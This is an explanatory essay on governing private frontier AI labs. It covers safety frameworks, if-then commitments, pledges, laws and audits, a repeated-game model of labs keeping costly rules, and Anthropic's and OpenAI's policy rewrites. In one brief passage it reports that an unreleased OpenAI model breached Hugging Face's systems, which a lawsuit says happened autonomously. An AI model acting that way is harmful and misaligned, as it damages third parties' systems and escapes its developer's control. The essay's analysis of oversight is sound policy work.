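# What stable governance of private frontier AI companies would require

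## Who writes the safety rules for frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Nearly all of it is built by private companies, known in the field as labs. The best-known American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia also develop large models, as do Mistral in France and Zhipu AI and Minimax in China. The labs write most of the safety rules for their own models, including which dangers to look for, what test result should cause alarm, and what happens after that. California and the European Union have written some of this into law, but their lawmakers left much of the content to the companies.

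The rules mostly concern severe harm, on the scale of mass casualties or attacks on critical infrastructure, rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the rules of twelve companies. Nearly all cover the risk that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon and the risk that it helps someone carry out cyberattacks. Half also cover automated AI research, in which a model does the work of expert researchers and so speeds up the development of stronger models. Fewer, including those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, deal directly with loss of control, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and the developer cannot reliably stop it.

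### From training to release

A lab trains a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The finished weights are a very large file, and anyone who copies it has the model, which is why the rules also cover theft. The lab then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do, and "red teams" try to trick it into misbehaving. If management is satisfied, the lab releases the model, often as a service on computers the lab controls, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Some labs publish the weights instead, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

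An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had set out when or how often they test, and these policies usually include tests during training as well as before and after release.

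### One commitment, from test to safeguard

A safety framework is a document in which a lab states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test finds one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the lab commits to apply specified safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified capability.

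*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, works through one example in detail. An AI lab first chooses a "tripwire", a capability that no model should have without extra protection. Here, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

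Next the lab has to find out whether its model is near the tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined amateurs the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is more practical, but it is slow and expensive, so labs have relied mostly on easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that fails at something simpler than advising a weapon-maker probably cannot advise one, but passing does not show that it can. Even a failure is weak evidence if the testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. Because the tests are this uncertain, a lab can leave a buffer and act when the results suggest that the tripwire is close, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

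In the "then" half of the example, the lab may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, which a red team can test. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. A lab that cannot do both should not release or keep the model, which in practice means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

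OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. Its framework required adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at the "Critical" level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests of a coming model named Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools, the model could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and the stronger safeguards were now required. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and interpreted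 the results, and it was revising the framework while it was still determining whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

METR sorted what the twelve frameworks contained at the end of 2025 into nine elements.

| Element | What the lab sets out | Labs, out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
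| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse by customers | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it avoids underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it evaluates | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company oversees compliance | 12 |
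| Updating | How it will change the framework | 12 |

All twelve labs had provided for changing their rules, but four had given no conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each element was present, and the firmness of the wording varies a good deal. For example, METR counts both OpenAI and xAI as having capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote "We do not deploy models" that reach the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, while xAI described thresholds it "may utilize".

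### How the rules arose

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint safety promises, a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September. The companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in security, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

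The first company policies date from autumn 2023. METR had proposed such policies earlier that year. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI issued its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December, describing it as "a living document".

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.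 The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Legislators were the next to write rules. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a 2025 Code of Practice as a way of meeting them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

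On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The newest pledge came in early December, when several of the same companies and Microsoft accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

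### Pledge, policy, standard, law and audit

News reports often use these five words interchangeably, but the texts they describe differ in who can change them and in what happens after a breach. Suppose a lab should test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it.

A pledge is a promise that a lab's chief executive makes to a president or the public about what the lab will do. Pledges are usually short, and a company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps some political trouble. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

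A company policy is more detailed. In it, the lab specifies the tests, the threshold and who decides, and employees can work from it. A safety framework is one such policy. The company's leadership adopted it and can amend it unless a law or contract prevents that.

A standard specifies what doing the job properly involves, such as how skilled the testers must be, how long they must try, and which result counts as a pass. A good standard is precise enough that two people examining the same lab independently would reach the same verdict, and a body outside the company normally writes it. Frontier AI has few standards of this sort. In 2024, the Carnegie primer described the testing of catastrophic capabilities as a very young field. The accord's signatories agreed a timetable with the White House in December 2026 that requires each of them to have "minimum internal standards" for its technical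 controls by 31 January 2027. Because these standards are internal, each of the six companies could set a different minimum.

A law binds a lab whether or not the lab agrees, and a public authority can penalise a breach. A law can also require a lab to follow its own policy. Under SB 53, the lab still writes its own framework, but it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow it.

In an audit, an independent outsider with access to non-public information checks whether a lab's claims and practices meet a standard. The audit does not set that standard, and its value is limited by how good the standard is. If an auditor checks a lab against its own policy and finds no fault, outsiders learn that the lab followed the policy, but they must still judge whether the policy is any good. Auditors also cannot punish a lab, so any penalty depends on a regulator, court, customer or investor acting on the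 report.

### Who does what in December 2026

Frontier AI companies write their own safety rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that even California trusts the companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and assigns public bodies to verify their claims. The federal government has written its own framework for vetting models before release, which it reviewed with the leading companies on 4 August 2026. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the text, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

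Testing is more widely shared, with governments and private evaluators now doing some of the work alongside the labs' own staff. The US Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, signed agreements in May 2026 to test those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as embedded assessors with access close to an employee's, on terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The accord's auditors are not yet in place. All six signatories have agreed to hire one by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

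Labs still largely judge for themselves what their test results mean. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in the United States a lab ordinarily also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient for release. The companies disagree about whether that should continue. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous model, while Meta rejects any review before release. Google wants developers to certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision.

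Whether a company can be punished for breaking a safety rule depends on the rule. Nobody can fine a company simply for breaking the White House accord or the Seoul commitments. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable federal statute, and Trump opposes one. Private plaintiffs can also sue after harm has occurred. Duball reported that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach, filed in San Francisco, accuse OpenAI of violating a computer-fraud statute. According to the same report, they argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying its model acted autonomously.

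## What makes governance improvised and what makes it stable

Whether a lab keeps a safety rule once the rule becomes expensive depends not only on its wording but also on who interprets it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Economists call lasting arrangements of this kind institutions. The economic historian Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined them as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". He included formal constraints, such as laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs and codes of conduct. Under this definition, a safety framework is an institution only to the extent that it constrains someone.

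North used game theory to explain why people need institutions. People who pursue their own gain usually cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others behaved before, and are few in number. They cooperate less when any of these conditions is missing. An effective institution makes up for poor conditions by making it more rewarding to cooperate or less rewarding to break a deal. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, which should help. But outsiders know little about how a lab has behaved, and a lab that expects the race to end soon with one winner has less reason to protect its reputation.

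### What an immature field lacks

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell defined an organisational field as a set of organisations that together "constitute a recognized area of institutional life" (quoted in *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast guide to their paper by Talking About Organizations). Its members include the makers of similar products and their suppliers, customers and regulators (Wooten and Hoffman, *Organizational Fields*, 2017). Frontier AI is such a field, with labs, chip makers, cloud companies, evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as CAISI. Early researchers mostly expected the members of a field to become more alike. Later researchers paid more attention to how members fight over the rules, which better describes frontier AI in 2026.

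North's history of trade gives an idea of what a field needs to mature. A medieval merchant who sent goods to a foreign port could not rely on neighbours or relatives to keep a buyer honest. Over several centuries, European merchants developed standard weights and measures, notarial records and merchant courts, and states gradually took over much of the enforcement. In the suq, the bazaar economy of North Africa and the Middle East, weights stayed only partly standardised and nobody published prices. Traders there made money by knowing more than the other party, and becoming better informed gave them no reason to change the system.

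Frontier AI has no agreed measure of risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compared five lab frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, with practice in older industries. It noted that NASA frequently publishes its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt. None of the five frameworks described a process for producing such an estimate.

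The field also has no trained profession comparable to accountancy. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball recalled that early drafts of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act required audits but did not specify who would perform them or what qualifications auditors would need.

AI governance also lacks settled procedures. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain health threats within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* found no equivalent for AI and warned that labs and governments might have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

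It is also unclear who has authority. Bailey (2026) argued in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the country needs to establish who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse.

### Improvised and stable governance

Governance is improvised when people who have the most at stake, or who follow no set procedure, settle a rule, its meaning or its exceptions only once a case arises. A lab improvises if its executives decide during launch week what their threshold meant. A government can improvise too. After US officials restricted new models in June 2026, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to win approval.

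Governance is stable when people follow its rules even to their own disadvantage and change them only through a known procedure. It still leaves room for judgement. Courts, for example, often settle what a law means only after a dispute has begun, but the judge has no stake in the result, and both sides know the procedure in advance.

Six tests help to tell the two apart:

1. The rule exists before the case arises.
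2. Someone other than the regulated company settles disputes about its meaning.
3. Outsiders can discover a breach.
4. A breach costs more than it gains.
5. Changes follow a procedure with notice.
6. Competitors must follow the rule too.

A lab that sets its threshold after seeing the test results can place it above them. But companies have reasons to leave thresholds vague. Mengesha observed that ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger limits what its managers can do.

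Even a rule written well in advance will be unclear in some cases, so somebody has to interpret it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. Within a day the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of the dispute. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the disputed safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. Ball declined to say who was right. He was worried that no trusted institution could decide, which left people to argue about it on the internet.

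Regulated organisations can also end up defining what a public law means. Wooten and Hoffman describe the sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 study of employers subject to American equal-opportunity law, which did not specify how to demonstrate compliance. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, the government accepted these as evidence of compliance, and the practice spread.

A lab that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose that launching six weeks early is worth $200 million and that outsiders would discover one breach in four. The penalty would have to exceed $800 million to deter the lab. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to four in five, anything over $250 million would be enough. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. Gallagher contrasted that with Anthropic's revenue, which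 was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A lab that breaks the law may also lose customers and staff, which could easily matter more than the fine.

If a lab can amend its rules whenever it likes, it can change a rule instead of breaking it. North described a similar problem with kings who wanted merchants to trust them with capital. A king could promise not to seize property, or others could take away his power to do so. Such promises seldom lasted, because wars kept emptying the treasury. In England, investors became more secure after 1688, when Parliament became supreme over the Crown.

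Finally, a rule that binds only one company gives its rivals an advantage. Gallagher argued that Anthropic's original policy, which the company weakened in February 2026, failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

### Three days before a launch

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on Friday. On Tuesday its red team finds that the model gives novices enough help with a dangerous pathogen to cross the lab's threshold. Building stronger safeguards would take six weeks, and a competitor plans to launch a similar model the following week.

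Suppose first that the rule is in a private internal memo, and such a model can't launch until the safeguards are in place. When the executives meet on Wednesday, someone points out that the testers were unusually persistent and argues that the threshold was meant for ordinary users. The executives can accept that interpretation, grant an exception or rewrite the memo, and nobody outside will know unless an employee leaks the decision. The head of safety may still win the argument, but only by persuading colleagues who want to launch.

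If the lab has published the same rule as a policy, the executives have to consider how a launch would look, because critics can quote the threshold back at them. But the lab still holds the test results and chooses how to describe them in the model's accompanying report. It can announce that the model fell short of the threshold "under realistic conditions", or quickly post a new version of the policy. Outsiders would notice the change and complain, but the lab might decide it could live with the complaints.

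With an audited policy, an independent auditor can read the red team's records and conclude that the model crossed the threshold. An auditor who works inside the lab might object on Wednesday, before Friday's launch, while one who visits once a year might discover the problem months after it. Either auditor can report the breach but cannot stop the launch. If the lab can amend its policy on Thursday, the auditor may have to check the launch against the new text.

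Now suppose a statute sets the threshold, requires the lab to report the result within a day, and allows a regulator to delay the launch. The lab can challenge the regulator's interpretation in court. It can also ask for a different threshold, but the notice period would run well past Friday. Waiting still hurts the lab, though less than before, because the competitor has to pass the same test.

| Test | Private rule | Published policy | Audited policy | Statute with a regulator |
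|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule exists before the case | Yes, but only staff know it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else settles its meaning | No | No | Auditor gives an opinion | Regulator, then a court |
| Outsiders can discover a breach | Only through a leak | Only from what the lab discloses | Yes, within the auditor's access | Yes, if the regulator can inspect |
| Breach costs more than it gains | Unlikely | Only if the damage to reputation is large | Only if others act on the report | If penalties are high enough |
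| Changes need notice | No | No | Only if the audit contract requires it | Yes |
| Competitors must follow it | No | No | No | Yes, where the law applies |

The statute in this example is stronger than SB 53. SB 53 prescribes no particular safety standard, according to a California Assembly analysis, so it leaves the threshold to the lab. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a California lab must review its framework every year and publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A regulator with the power to stop the launch but no published criteria for doing so would not solve the problem either, because the government would then be improvising instead of the lab.

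### Stable rules can change often

American accounting standards are stable in this sense even though the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) keeps amending them. FASB, a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, which companies listed on US stock exchanges generally follow when they report their finances. Private firms audit the accounts. A company can write to the board to object to a standard, but it cannot change the standard itself, even when it is about to report a loss.

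FASB, the US accounting standards board, follows a set process to change a standard, according to PwC's accounting podcast. The board votes to publish a draft, and its staff collect comment letters and summarise them at a public meeting. The board then reconsiders the draft and votes on a final version. It issued one such draft, *Codification Improvements* (2025), on 22 January and took comments until 22 April. In 2025 FASB also asked the public what it should change next, after hearing from more than 200 investors, accountants, academics and others, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB seeks input on standard-setting priorities*. FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates US brokers, also has to follow a set process, submitting its rule changes to the SEC.

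The concepts behind the standards also change, but slowly. Munter (2024), writing as the SEC's chief accountant, recalled that the board issued its first statement of concepts in 1978, decided on a more comprehensive revision in 2014 and finished it in July 2024. A year earlier, Munter (2023) urged the board to make its process timely as well as robust.

This procedure would be too slow for frontier AI. In 2026, 25 days passed between OpenAI being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and confirming that it had. The comment period alone for the 2025 accounting draft lasted 90 days. A workable version would need a faster track for urgent cases, with its limits agreed beforehand.

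A known procedure can also favour insiders. In Thomson Reuters' *Early Warning System or Echo Chamber* (2026), an anonymous senior accountant complained that the FASB tends to "recycle members" through its advisory groups. The board's parent foundation has an online form that lets outsiders question whether the board has followed due process, as described in Journal of Accountancy's *How the Financial Accounting Foundation plans to strengthen oversight*. The form helps if the board skips a step, but it may do little if the same people keep giving the advice.

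### A weak rule can hold perfectly

None of the six tests shows whether a rule is any good. A lab could promise to halt only if its model designs a weapon without human help, and keep that promise for years while the model helps amateurs design weapons. Its competitors could follow the same rule without sacrificing anything.

Some existing rules have this weakness. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. Gallagher raised a similar problem with the framework that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, describing the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. She wrote that an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic was following the framework, because the company had designed it to be easy to satisfy.

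Collman and colleagues were more worried about dangers that a lab leaves out of its framework. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them because, it said, researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. The company could have kept every promise in that policy and still released a dangerously persuasive model. The later Anthropic and OpenAI policies may differ, but complying with a list of known risks is still little evidence that a model is safe from unknown ones.

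### Whether it is too early to fix the rules

One reason to hold back is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law can adapt, as it often does. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold. In September 2026 Semafor made the same complaint about California's new law on independent verification organisations (private auditors that check labs under a government licence), arguing that such laws go out of date almost immediately.

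Lawmakers therefore face what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, that evidence may come from harm to the public. SB 53 is an attempt to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose more about risks before lawmakers decide what else to require.

Ball defends laws like SB 53 by starting from the same uncertainty. He argued in February 2026 that nobody yet knows the best safeguards, and that officials who tried to write them down would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards are feasible. He therefore preferred to let the labs work out the details for now. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, but his argument does not depend on trusting the labs. In the same essay, he called for independent bodies to verify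 that the labs keep their promises.

The usual reply is that a legislature can fix the procedure and leave the content open. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Similarly, under Bailey's proposal, experts would score the severity of a model's risks, and each score would correspond to a response chosen in advance. They could revise the scoring as the science improved without negotiating a new response every time.

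This reply answers the worry about outdated thresholds better than the worry about lock-in. North emphasised that institutions are hard to undo once organisations have adapted to them, and that applies to a badly designed agency as much as to a bad threshold. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are, and would limit their powers and keep them under political oversight. They also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for certainty may have nobody ready to act when it comes.

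Still, some choices require much less foresight than others. Lawmakers can decide who may inspect a lab's records, who hears an appeal and how much notice a change requires without knowing which capability will be most dangerous in two years. Setting the threshold requires that knowledge, so it makes sense to keep the threshold easier to revise than the procedure around it.

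## The argument that self-written safety rules cannot hold

A safety framework usually passes the easiest of the six tests, because the lab writes the rule before the case arises. But the same lab goes on to interpret the rule, report on it and amend it. Several critics conclude that such a rule will not survive serious commercial pressure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lab that keeps a costly safety rule alone loses ground to its rivals.
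2. The lab decides for itself whether the rule applies to its model.
3. Outsiders know too little about the model to contradict the lab.
4. A lab that breaks or rewrites its rule pays little for doing so.
5. The rule therefore gives way when it costs the most to keep.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made an early version of this case in July 2024, writing that safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. In their view, the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a safety-minded lab has to act like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier. Gallagher adds that the companies write the standard and grade themselves against it. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that a lab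 that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers to competitors, and may then lose the investors whose money would buy computing power for the next model.

The argument holds even if executives are honest. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, described the pressure from inside in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Staff understood the old policy to require Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if a model crossed the next thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. He was defending the decision to loosen the policy, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure, but few people were better placed to observe it.

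### Two labs and one rule

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how competition, detection and fines interact. Two labs each choose whether to keep or drop a costly safety rule. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the game is the same for its rival.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the rule | 8 | 2 |
| Lab drops the rule | 10 | 4 |

If the rival keeps the rule, the lab gets 10 by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If the rival drops the rule, the lab gets 4 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dropping the rule gains a lab 2 either way, so two labs that care only about their own payoffs will both drop it and get 4 each, although they would have had 8 each if both had kept it.

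Labs release one model after another, though, so a lab that cheats on one release may lose its rival's cooperation on later ones. Suppose that the game repeats with no known last round, and that both labs keep the rule until one discovers that the other has broken it, after which both drop it for good. Let q be the chance per round that the rival discovers a breach. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to the lab now. A patient lab that expects the race to continue has a δ close to 1.

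A breach gains 2 immediately. If the rival discovers it, the lab gets 4 instead of 8 in every later round. The present value of that loss is 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ and so on, which adds up to 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule pays only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 4qδ ≥ 2 − 2δ. Moving the δ terms to the left gives δ(2 + 4q) ≥ 2, and so:

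δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

The same condition applies to a lab that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught, because each undetected breach leaves it where it started.

If rivals always discover a breach (q = 1), keeping the rule is worthwhile for a lab with a discount factor of at least 0.33. If they discover one breach in ten (q = 0.1), the lab needs a discount factor of at least 0.83. If a lab thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the race will end before the next round, its discount factor cannot exceed 0.67, however patient it is. It will therefore break the rule unless rivals discover at least one breach in four.

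A fine can also deter a lab from dropping the rule, even without future rounds. If the expected fine (the fine times the chance of paying it) is above 2, dropping the rule is no longer profitable, whatever the rival does. A regulator who catches one breach in ten would therefore have to set the fine above 20. That is over twice what the lab earned by cheating, and a lab with no other assets could not pay it.

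The model leaves out several features of the real industry. There are more than two frontier labs, and they are not equally strong. The payoffs count only the labs' gains and losses, so they exclude harm to other people from an unsafe AI model. A real lab may also wrongly suspect a breach, and in this game one false alarm would end cooperation permanently. Most importantly, the payoffs are assumptions. If customers paid enough extra for safety, a lab that dropped the rule alone might get 7 instead of 10, and it would have no reason to drop the rule while its rival kept it.

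Karnofsky denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the leaders are in a worse position than players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. That threat cannot deter a company that would rather race than see everyone slow down.

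*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a more detailed model of the race, in which precautions take money and time. A lab that ignores them moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. If ignoring precautions makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, each lab's interests conflict with those of the group only when a lab that never takes precautions has a chance of disaster between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, self-interest is enough to make labs careful, and below it the labs do better as a group by taking the risk. The calculation again leaves out harm to the public, so the lower limit does not show how much risk a society should accept.

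Han and colleagues also tested voluntary commitments. Pairs of labs could agree to work safely, and a lab that broke the agreement faced a sanction from its partner or an outside institution. A lab that had promised nothing was free to take risks. This produced more safety in the disputed range than punishment alone, without penalising risk-taking that benefited the group. Voluntary promises can therefore work in theory, but the promises in this model were mutual and enforced, and a lab's own safety framework is neither. Detection also matters, and an earlier model of the race, *To regulate or not* (2019), includes a chance at each step that someone discovers a lab is working unsafely, which it treats as a simple form of regulation.

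### Whether caution loses customers

Some safety work is good for business. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt other people. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and a lab that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Labs therefore have a strong commercial reason to work on such faults, even without a written rule.

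Customers put the least pressure on labs to prevent catastrophic misuse, the kind of risk that safety frameworks mostly cover. A business that buys a model to draft contracts cannot easily tell whether the model would also help a stranger make a pathogen, and it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Because such disasters are rare and uncertain, a lab that spends heavily on preventing them gets no dependable commercial return.

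Labs do have a shared reputation to protect. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators realised that the public would judge them all by the worst of them. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing details began to emerge, other operators pressed the two sides to settle. A disaster at one AI lab could similarly discredit the others. But each lab would pay for its own precautions while its competitors shared the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the precautions to the others. Concern for the industry's reputation therefore gives a lab more reason to support a common rule than to follow a costly one alone.

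Anthropic's record is the best evidence against the claim that competition defeats every costly rule. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company also found that it could apply the safeguards at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, without such a policy.

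The next step would have demanded far more. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before it had to make that choice. This evidence covers only one company and comes from that company and one of its staff. It fits a narrower claim than the critics make, that a lab may keep a burdensome but manageable rule and give up one that would stop it from competing. Karnofsky does not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

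### The company as its own judge

Self-judgement matters more because the tests do not give clear results. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot show whether the risk is low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies end. Two honest people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a manager who wants to launch it can choose the convenient one without lying.

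Employees could make it harder for a lab to weaken its own safety rules. They know far more than outsiders, and labs would struggle to replace them. Trout notes that California does not enforce contracts that stop staff from moving to a competitor. A written rule can also give employees more leverage in ordinary disagreements. Anthropic had published a report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky recalls that when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

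But staff do not always use their power to defend a safety rule. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. The threat was credible, and its purpose was to restore the company's leadership. Employees who own shares also stand to gain from a successful launch. Staff can make some decisions very damaging for a lab, but nobody can count on them to object to the ones that break a safety rule.

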